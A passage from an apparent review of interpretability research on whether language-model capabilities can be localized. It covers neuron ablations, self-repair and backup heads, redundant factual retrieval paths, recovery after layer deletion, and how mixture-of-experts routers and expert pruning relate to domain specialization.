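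The larger drop in English is only weak evidence of selectivity, because the tests are too different to compare directly. Guessing would score about 17% on the English average of ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and MMLU, but about 33% on XNLI, which has three possible answers. As a share of above-chance accuracy, the losses are nearly the same, at about 20% in English and 18% on XNLI. A fairer experiment would use the same questions in both languages and compare the German-pruned model with one pruned for Chinese, to see whether each does better in its own language.

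The result is only modest evidence of sufficiency, because the retained neurons made up three quarters of the model. They preserved about 91% of the original score on XQuAD and 92% on XNLI. Zhao and colleagues also pruned 45% of Llama3-8B's parameters, this time removing some whole layers and trying to keep only what three specialized tests needed. The average score on those tests fell from 59.7 to 50.6, and MMLU fell from 63.1 to 48.4, so the model retained much of its general knowledge even though the researchers weren't trying to preserve it.

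### Shared capabilities and single facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Capability Localization* that shared capabilities can be localized to neurons but individual facts cannot. To test this for facts, they wrote 1,000 statements in five wordings each and applied three published localization methods to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With the best method, the parts of the model selected for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3%.

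To locate a capability, they estimated each MLP neuron's average contribution to the right answers across a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages. They then split each dataset in half and compared the neurons found with each half. For GSM8K in Llama2-7B, the two sets overlapped by 96.4%, although they made up only 0.14% of the MLP neurons.

This does not establish consistency, which requires the same neurons to matter across different examples. The facts experiment compares single prompts, while the capabilities experiment compares averages over hundreds of questions. Two averages over 800 maths questions can agree even if each question depends on different neurons. When Li and Subramani compared neurons example by example, they found very little reuse.

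To test whether the selected neurons were necessary, Huang and colleagues erased them. The table shows how many points Llama2-7B then lost on Emotion (identifying the emotion in a text), IMDb (judging film reviews) and Code25K (programming).

| Neurons erased | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with GSM8K | 16 | 37 | 4.2 |
| Found with Emotion | 14 | 36 | 5.8 |
| Found with Code25K | 16 | 2.6 | 8 |

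Erasing random neurons lowered the Emotion and Code25K scores by only 0.13 points each, so the selected neurons are necessary for these tests, but it is less clear that they are necessary for the skills. Erasing them cut accuracy on Emotion from 17.6% to 3.4%, which is probably worse than guessing, so the damaged model may have stopped answering in the expected form. The experiment cannot test necessity for maths, because the intact model scored 0% on GSM8K.

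The neurons are not very selective either. Erasing the neurons found with GSM8K or Code25K harmed performance on Emotion slightly more than erasing those found with Emotion itself. The Emotion and Code25K neurons do show a weak double dissociation. Erasing the Emotion neurons did far more harm on IMDb, while erasing the Code25K neurons did more harm on Code25K, though by only 2.2 points.

To test sufficiency, Huang and colleagues trained only the selected maths neurons on GSM8K and left the rest of the model unchanged, rather than running those neurons alone. After one pass through the training data, Llama2-7B scored 24.5%, while training an equal number of random neurons left it at 0%. Training the maths neurons is therefore unusually effective. However, when they set the maths neurons to zero and trained all the others, the model scored 25.4%. Other neurons can evidently replace them after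 training, so the maths neurons do not have the fifth property, lack of redundancy.

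## Redundant routes and recovery after removal

After Huang and colleagues erased a model's maths neurons, they could still train its other neurons to solve maths problems. This is one reason to think that other parts of a model might be able to do a given part's work. Later parts may also compensate within a single run, without further training, or the model may already have had several routes to the answer.

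If later parts of the model compensate during the run, removing a part does less damage than its role would suggest, so the part looks unimportant. Extra routes can have the same effect, but they have no effect if the model never uses them. Relearning can't distort an ablation experiment, because nobody trains the model between the removal and the test, but it determines whether a removed skill stays removed.

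### Self-repair within a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model and record how much each layer's output directly adds to the score of the model's preferred answer.
2. Replace one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt.
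3. Record the direct contributions of the later layers again.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's score by less than that layer's direct contribution. The drop would have equaled that contribution if later layers had not reacted, and exceeded it if they had also relied on the missing layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes such self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout.

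Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is the self-repair. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with less than half of what it adds. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that supported the right answer raised that answer's score.

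Some of this recovery is a side effect of rescaling. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's length. Suppose the stream has length 10, with a component of 8 towards the right answer and 6 in other directions. Dividing by the length gives a component of 0.8 towards the answer. Removing a head that added 0.5 towards the answer reduces the original component to 7.5, but also shortens the stream to about 9.6. The rescaled component is then 0.78, instead of the 0.75 it would be if the length had stayed at 10, although no other part of the model has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation can change the length considerably, which is another reason to be careful with it.

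### Backup or released opposition

Even when later parts react to a removal, they may not be taking over the missing part's function. In the invented example below, P adds 1.0 to the right answer's score in two models. In the first model, Q is a backup that adds 0.7 only when P is missing. In the second, Q subtracts 70% of whatever P adds. The table shows the combined contribution of P and Q to the right answer's score.

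| Removed | Q is a backup | Q opposes P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| P | 0.7 | 0 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the score by 0.3 in both models. The redundancy formula, applied to scores instead of accuracies, also gives 0.7 in both, since 1.0 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7 and 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = 0.7. But only the backup can replace P, so a positive redundancy value is not enough to show that two parts do the same job. A researcher also has to check whether removing Q lowers the score further once P is gone.

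Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this kind of check to search for backups. They first remove a known set of heads S, then rank every other head u by

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present

In the example, the growth is positive for the backup and negative for the opponent. Gong and colleagues prove that any method that scores units one at a time in the intact model, such as attribution patching or EAP-IG, can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a useless head. Their method needs about two evaluations per candidate head, far fewer than testing every pair, but the researcher must already know S.

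In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the right name during indirect object identification, and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who had removed only the three heads might have concluded that the task barely depends on them.

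The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 58% for EAP-IG and 50% expected by chance. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method does not simply find heads that react to any disturbance. The evidence from other cases is weaker, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between the growth score and a separate measure of repair across four mechanisms.

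Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair is only the release of existing opposition. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal from these neurons with a factor λ, where 1 gave its normal value, 0 a neutral value, and −1 the value it would have for the opposite answer.

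If a later unit switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 responded reliably. Of those 68, 52 had a negative γ, meaning that they supported the right answer more as the signal weakened. The team calls these units counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. However, the team chose units whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to other units. The team also studied only one task.

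A unit's response can follow a straight line whether or not the unit can do the missing work. In the invented example, both versions of Q could follow such a line with γ = −0.7. The backup, with own = 0.7, contributes 0 normally and 0.7 when P's signal is neutral. The opponent, with own = 0, contributes −0.7 normally and 0 when the signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the response is gradual and that opposition is common, but their equation also allows for real backups.

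Backup and reduced suppression may both occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten attention heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt. As more of these heads were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative routes by controlling which layers process the name of a person or thing. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

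1. Find the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" need no further processing. To test a layer, copy its output for the name into all later layers and check that the model still answers "German".
2. Choose a few layers to process the name. In the skipped layers between them, replace its vectors with those for "Bill Gates". If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", it did not need the skipped layers.
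3. Build a path by skipping as many layers as possible at each step.
4. Search again, this time allowing the path to end at any later layer.

They tested each model on 2,000 facts it knew. The path lengths in the table include the initial token vectors.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of first path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer of first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
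| Average length of second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer of second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts have at least two paths, and each path usually spans more than one layer. About two thirds of the first paths in Llama skip no layers, so they are less scattered than the paper's title suggests. In Qwen, 79% of the first paths skip at least one layer. For about a third of the facts in each model, the start of one path could also be joined to the end of the other.

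The model may not use the second paths in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether these deeper layers help retrieve the fact or whether the paths are remnants of training. Their intervention often passes vectors directly to a layer, skipping several that would normally process them first. Where the paths end also depends on what fills the skipped layers. Llama's second paths ended at layer 13.9 on average when the researchers used vectors for another name, and at layer 17.7 when they used earlier vectors for the same name. Two different paths can also share a layer, such as layer 3, and removing that layer could break both.

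These results carry over to skills only in part. A fact links one entity to one answer, while a calculation may need several numbers and operations at different token positions. A skill can survive the loss of any one part only if every step has an alternative. In Bair and colleagues' experiment, removing the two heads that fetch the numbers sharply lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score, so the model seems to lack a full alternative for at least one step of arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that self-repair does not seem to occur for the heads that continue repeated sequences. A model could therefore have several routes to most facts and still depend on a few heads for a skill.

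### Where a fact is traced and where it can be edited

If a model retrieves facts in several steps, the best place to change a fact may not be where it is stored. Researchers often locate facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the vectors for an entity's name and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method to choose a middle MLP block, then overwrote facts with a small change to its weights. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

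Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing scores with the success of edits to the same MLP layers. For ordinary edits that replace one fact with another, a layer's tracing score did not predict whether editing that layer would work well. The layer's position was a much better predictor. Even in an editing task designed to resemble causal tracing, the tracing score mattered far less than the choice of layer.

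One explanation is that an edit to a fact, like Fu and colleagues' low-rank edits to skills, may overwhelm the old answer with a new signal and leave the stored fact unchanged. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that edits work by changing a necessary step in processing the name, but they did not test this by editing facts. Wang and Veitch later altered models' behaviour by changing the activity of attention heads, and found that randomly chosen heads worked about as well as those chosen by localization. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part stores the fact.

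### Recovery after layers are deleted

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from four models, mainly layers that change the residual stream little, and then trained the models briefly. The training examples covered several skills, including maths and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool). The table shows the models' scores as a percentage of their original scores after the deletion, after training on 1 million tokens, and after training on 4.48 million.

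| Model | Layers deleted | Function calling | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 → 88 → 90 | 7 → 38 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 0 → 21 → 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 6 → 15 → 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 → 97 → 98 | 2 → 21 → 37 |

Function calling and maths almost disappeared in every model after layers were deleted, but function calling then returned much faster. Part of the function-calling ability had probably survived in the remaining layers and only needed reconnecting. Dhoka and colleagues restored some of it by correcting the models' internal activity with a simple linear patch that requires no training. Many of the failures were also in format. After the deletion, only 6% of Llama's function calls, and none of Qwen's, were well formed enough for a program to read.

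But the training also taught the models new things. After 1 million tokens, Llama's score for producing correctly structured data was 149% of its original score, so at least 32% of the final score was not recovery. The intact models had written the training examples, and the researchers had kept only those that showed the skill. The maths examples used questions from the training portion of GSM8K, the benchmark the researchers also used for testing. A high score after training therefore reflects both what survived the removal and what the model learned during training.

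To distinguish the two, a researcher needs a comparison model that never had the skill. In a made-up example, a damaged model reaches 60% on arithmetic after training on 1 million tokens. If a similar model that had never seen arithmetic also needs 1 million tokens to reach 60%, arithmetic is just easy to learn. If it needs 50 million, something useful must have survived in the damaged model. Dhoka and colleagues had no such comparison. Michaud and colleagues came closer with their small networks, because they kept the retraining too short for a network to learn the skill from scratch.

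For a large language model, this control would require training a second model on text without arithmetic. That is expensive, and removing all the arithmetic from the text is hard. The control is more practical for researchers who already train their own models, for example to confine a skill to chosen parts. Even then, if the damaged model learned arithmetic faster than the comparison model, that would not prove that arithmetic itself had remained. The damaged model might have kept general ways of representing numbers, which it also uses for dates and prices, and which the comparison model had developed less well.

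Facts allow a cleaner test. After removing 1,000 unrelated facts from a model, a researcher could retrain it on 500 of them and test it on the other 500. If the model recalls those too, they must have survived the removal, because the retraining data did not contain them. A similar test for skills could retrain the model on addition and test it on subtraction, but it would still need the comparison model, since learning to add may help a model learn to subtract.

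Slow recovery in a short training run does not prove that a skill has been removed. Dhoka and colleagues fitted recovery curves to training runs of up to 300,000 tokens. For maths, the curves predicted gains of at most 10% of the original score in Qwen and 4% in SmolLM2. After 4.48 million tokens, the actual scores were 29% and 34% of the original.

A model that recovers quickly may still have needed the part that was removed. If someone removed the two heads that fetch numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that do the calculation would remain intact, and brief training might teach other heads to fetch the numbers. Removing the original heads would then disable arithmetic, but only until the model was retrained.

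## What mixture-of-experts routers respond to

In a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, researchers have to find out which neurons work together. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block is already divided into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether these models keep code in one place and medicine in another, as one would expect them to if any model does.

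### The expert layer

In the form that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) give in their survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, leaving out the random noise that some designs add, the layer takes a token's vector h and computes

s = Ph

wₑ = exp(sₑ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σₑ wₑ Eₑ(h)

The router is the matrix P, with one row per expert. An expert's score sₑ is the dot product of its row with the token's vector. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and both sums run over these k experts only. Each active expert Eₑ is an ordinary MLP block, and the layer adds the weighted sum y to the residual stream. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, only the first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

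| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 64 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts in each layer, which process every token.

The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so one line of Python may pass through dozens of experts. The attention heads aren't divided into experts, so a step that depends on them, such as fetching the numbers for a calculation, can't belong to any expert.

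### Load balancing and the word "expert"

Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts while the rest learn little. Developers often add a penalty to prevent this:

penalty = α Σᵢ fᵢqᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, qᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts, the sum is 0.5 if fᵢ and qᵢ are both 0.5 for each expert, and 0.82 if both are 0.9 for one expert and 0.1 for the other.

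Neither this penalty nor the ordinary training loss refers to subjects, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist in one. The penalty may even discourage specialization by subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that a small batch of training text covers few subjects. If a batch is mostly code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite an earlier finding that models trained with balancing over small batches use the same experts for every topic.

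The router also doesn't always pick the experts that would do best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the routers' choices in four models with alternatives that use the same amount of compute. The routers chose well on tokens the models were confident about, but on the uncertain tokens that matter in hard reasoning problems, they missed routes that would have led to better next-token predictions. Training scores only the route the model took, so it provides no signal about how a skipped expert would have performed. Even if an expert is good at some skill, the router may not send it the relevant tokens.

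### Tokens or domains

Early reports disagreed about what routers respond to. In 2024, the Mixtral paper found no obvious relation between a text's topic and the experts that processed it, and the OpenMoE paper reported that routing depended on the token itself, regardless of context. The DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE papers instead described experts that specialize in domains such as code or biology.

These models differ in ways that may explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute Mixtral's weak specialization to upcycling, which means building the experts from an already trained dense model. They attribute OpenMoE's results to insufficient training. DeepSeekMoE's developers added shared experts to handle common work so that the other experts could specialize. It also matters whether the router assigns single tokens or whole texts. *A theoretical model for task routing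 in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites an experiment in which routing each token separately often produced experts for shallow syntax, while sending a whole text to the same experts encouraged specialization by domain. The models in the table all route tokens separately.

### Measuring specialization

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reject both sides of the older dispute and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks. Part of their evidence is a score for how much an expert's tokens differ from those of its whole layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

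m = (p + q) / 2

JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the expert's tokens in category i, and qᵢ is the same share for the layer. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. The comparison with the layer is necessary because words like "the" are common everywhere, so an expert can receive them often without being specialized.

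Suppose code makes up 50% of the tokens routed to an expert, while the average for its layer is 10%. The average distribution m has 30% code. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from m is 0.126 bits for the expert and 0.168 bits for the layer, and the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.15 bits. An expert can therefore receive five times the usual share of code and still have a fairly low score.

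The result also depends on the choice of categories. Suppose half of the layer's code tokens are closing brackets, so closing brackets and other code each make up 5% of all the layer's tokens. The table shows the scores of three hypothetical experts.

| Expert receives | Code as one category | Brackets separate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% brackets, 25% other code | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50% brackets, no other code | 0.15 | 0.22 |
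| 10% brackets, no other code | 0 | 0.03 |

With a single category for code, the bracket expert in the second row looks the same as the general code expert in the first, and the third expert looks unspecialized. Splitting a category never lowers the score, and raises it only if the router picks the expert more often for some of the new categories than for others.

Herbst and colleagues grouped the tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary by the similarity of their output vectors, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They scored the tokens each expert received and, separately, the tokens its output promoted. In the late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. An expert that promoted everything in a broad cluster equally would have scored about the same with both, so these experts promote some tokens within a broad cluster more than others.

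This is weaker evidence against domain experts, because the clusters group tokens rather than texts. An expert that processed every word of every biology text would be a perfect domain expert, but with only 10 clusters it might look hardly specialized. Many of its tokens would be words like "the" and "of", which fall in the same clusters whatever the text is about.

### One task or eleven clusters

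The experts that Herbst and colleagues describe are often very specific. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is active inside formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and promotes closing brackets. Another OLMoE expert responds to parts of chemical names, such as the "amine" in "glutamine", and promotes word fragments that could continue them. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. But an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE is broader, responding mostly to legal and patent documents, which are close to a domain.

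To label an expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the largest vectors to the residual stream, and a language model summarized what these passages had in common. A second model used the summary to judge which of 20 new passages had strongly activated the expert; 10 of them had. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for choosing all 20 passages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen passages that had strongly activated the expert) and recall (the share of strongly activating passages that were chosen).

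They also wrote prompts to test the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". On most of these prompts, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. Only eight experts are active for any token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Still, the router would choose an average expert one time in eight, so the labels clearly predict something about routing. The control prompts are weaker evidence, because the router skipped the expert on 80% of prompts written for other experts but skips an average expert 87.5% of the time.

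Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method more strictly. Their scorer had to recognize any passage containing tokens that the router sent to the expert, even tokens on which the expert had little effect. Only 15% of the passages contained such tokens, so selecting every passage would score 0.26. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE it did worse than a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens, which scored 0.34, and 19% of its labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

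Lasy and colleagues argue that a single label fails because each expert serves many unrelated purposes. They used sparse-autoencoder features to identify these purposes:

1. For each expert, find the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose it.
2. Have a language model describe each feature.
3. Sort the descriptions of all the experts' features into about 50 clusters by meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

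The features of an expert for a single coherent domain would fall into one cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for random features. An expert's features are therefore more alike than random ones, but they still cover many subjects. One expert, for example, responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

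They compare this with superposition. A text about herbs rarely contains C code, so one expert can handle both with little interference, whereas two kinds of code would often need the same expert at the same time.

The count itself depends on how finely the features are clustered. With 50 clusters, two medical features might fall into different ones, and with 10 clusters no expert could score above 10. The count also weights every feature equally, so an expert that served one purpose 90% of the time could still score 11. Even with 45 features per expert, the descriptions that Lasy and colleagues generated scored only 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, so much of the routing remains unexplained.

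### Routing follows the token's vector

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive their account from the router's equation. For two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂, the scores differ by

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

If the vectors are nearly the same, the scores must be too, and the router will usually choose similar experts. Dissimilar vectors can also get similar scores, because P turns a vector with thousands of entries into perhaps 64 scores, so many differences between vectors don't affect the scores. In five models, similar vectors received similar scores, and dissimilar vectors sometimes did too. The paper's abstract describes similarity of the vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar routing, but these results only support "sufficient".

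This account is compatible with specialization by domain. The researchers found that mathematical texts and ordinary web pages had less similar vectors and differed more in which experts they used. On this account, a router separates domains to the extent that their vectors already differ.

Layer depth helps explain why routing seemed to depend more on the token in some studies than in others. In the first layers, a token's vector depends mostly on the token itself, while in later layers it contains more information from the context. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer's router sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the choices diverged in later layers.

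In the last layers, the vector may reflect the upcoming output more than the text the model has just read. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the overlap occurs because the model starts every answer with the same few formatting tokens. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not write out its reasoning first.

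The specific topic of a text is also a poor guide to its routing. The researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths questions and passed them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question written by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different questions written by the same model. Wording and style may therefore affect routing as much as the problem does. All the texts were mathematical, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether maths as a whole has its own experts.

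The load-balancing penalty affects which parts of a token's vector influence routing. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part μ shared by all tokens and a part specific to that token. If Pμ favoured some experts, every token would tend to go to them. The penalty therefore pushes the router to give μ the same score for every expert, so that μ changes neither the experts' ranking nor their weights. The router of gpt-oss-20b suppresses the shared part in this way, but the routers of two models trained without the penalty do not. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, argue that the shared part still limits specialization in current models. When they scored each token relative to a running average of the layer's vectors, the experts followed linguistic structure more closely.

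Experts also receive overlapping kinds of vectors. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) describes each expert by the 128 main directions in which its tokens' vectors vary. In six models, two experts' sets of directions typically differed about as much as one expert's overall set differed from the sets for small regions of its own input. The router's choices are still meaningful, since comparable sets of experts that it had not chosen left a median of 28% more of a token's vector unexplained than the chosen set did.

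### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that are used across all subjects. They sorted the multiple-choice questions of MMLU into nine domains, including maths, law and business, and the humanities, and averaged each expert's routing weight within each domain. They counted an expert as part of a layer's "standing committee" only if it was among the top k in more than 80% of the domains and its rank was consistently high.

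Every layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B had such a committee, with one to five members. In the most extreme case, layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. OLMoE's committees received between 14.5% and 44%. On average, the top experts for two domains had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.87. DeepSeek-V2-Lite formed committees even though it has shared experts for common work.

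However, Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all ended with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, that token would be the same in every domain, and the model would be about to choose an option each time. Committees could then form even if the experts specialized by domain in the rest of the question. This would also explain how a few experts can receive most of the weight in models whose developers tried to balance the load, since balancing applies to the average over all tokens.

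The researchers repeated the analysis on web texts in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, but often with different members. In layer 19, the MMLU committee consisted of experts 4, 14, 47 and 61, and the web committee of experts 4, 6, 22 and 25. The two committees shared at least one member in 8 of the 14 layers reported, far more than chance would produce. Some experts seem to handle very different texts, but this core is smaller than the MMLU results suggest.

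### Languages

The effect of language on routing depends strongly on layer depth. According to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), experts specialize in particular languages mainly in the early and late layers, while those in the middle layers serve all languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that English, Chinese and Arabic texts are routed to the most similar sets of experts in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* describes a similar arrangement, with language-specific regions around a shared region for meaning.

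The geometric account would predict this. Vectors in early layers reflect the current token and those in late layers reflect the next one, and both tokens usually differ between languages. Experts that look specialized for Chinese might therefore respond to Chinese characters rather than to the language. Researchers could check this with tokens that occur in several languages, such as digits. If the router sends a "7" in a Chinese sentence to different experts than a "7" in an English one, it is responding to more than the token.

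*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* also found no overlap between the experts specialized for languages and those specialized for maths and medicine, but this finding concerns only the most specialized experts for each. Lasy and colleagues caution that an expert often active on Spanish may have many other roles, and Spanish may be a small part of what it does.

### Reading, writing and labelling

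Many of these findings can be true of the same expert. Where OLMoE's LaTeX expert activates, the router reads a vector that presumably encodes that a bracket is open, and the expert writes a vector that promotes a closing bracket. A person who saw only the passages that activate the expert might label it "mathematics", while one who saw only its output might choose "punctuation". Much of the older dispute about tokens and domains was about which label to use. The geometric argument concerns the router's input, and the output scores of Herbst and colleagues concern what the expert writes.

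Researchers still disagree over whether one short description can cover most of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert's output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that makes the router choose it. The router might choose the LaTeX expert for eleven kinds of text, but the expert might produce a large output for only one of them. Both teams studied layer 15 of OLMoE, so somebody could test this by adding up the size of each expert's output separately for each of its clusters. A single label would be a fair summary only if one cluster accounted for most of the total.

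An expert can also serve several domains with different neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron in six models by the size of the vectors it contributes, including its expert's routing weight. They did this for nine groups of texts covering chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups and about 6% for random sets.

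For a typical group, 13–23% of experts had a disproportionate share of the neurons that mattered only for that group, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. The router also sent these experts a larger share of that group's tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Experts can therefore have a preferred domain and still contain neurons for others, which would blur the boundaries between experts.

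Because the scores include the routing weight, two samples that use the same experts will share some top neurons for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert had the same number of top neurons but they were chosen at random from that expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher. The difference between groups largely persisted when they compared only tokens that occurred in every domain, so most of it is not explained by Chinese and code having many tokens of their own.

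## Removing experts to test specialization

A router may send most medical text to a few experts even if the model could answer medical questions without them. Researchers have to remove experts to find out whether a domain depends on them. Developers already remove, or prune, experts to save memory, since a model must store all its experts, even those it rarely uses. Some of these pruning experiments use models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so they are the closest equivalent to ablation studies of frontier models.

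### Substitutes and controls

When an expert is removed, the router selects the one with the next-highest score instead. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the two highest-scoring run, removing the top one leaves the experts scoring 1 and 0 to run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A skill may therefore survive a removal because the substitute performs it nearly as well.

If a model can still solve maths problems with only the half of its experts that seem to matter most for maths, this alone does not show that maths has its own experts, because any half might have been enough. Researchers should also test the model's maths with a random half, or a half chosen using general text. Testing the maths-pruned model on other domains is just as important. If it can still code, the deleted experts may have been unnecessary for any task.

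### Maths, coding and science in DeepSeek-R1

In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran most of these controls on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. DeepSeek-R1 has about 48 times as many parameters as the largest model in which Bair and colleagues searched for attention heads.

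They ranked each layer's experts by their total routing weight on maths, science and coding problems. They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one of these domains. The table shows the model's accuracy on a test from each domain.

| Experts removed | Maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Maths only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
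| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Coding only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

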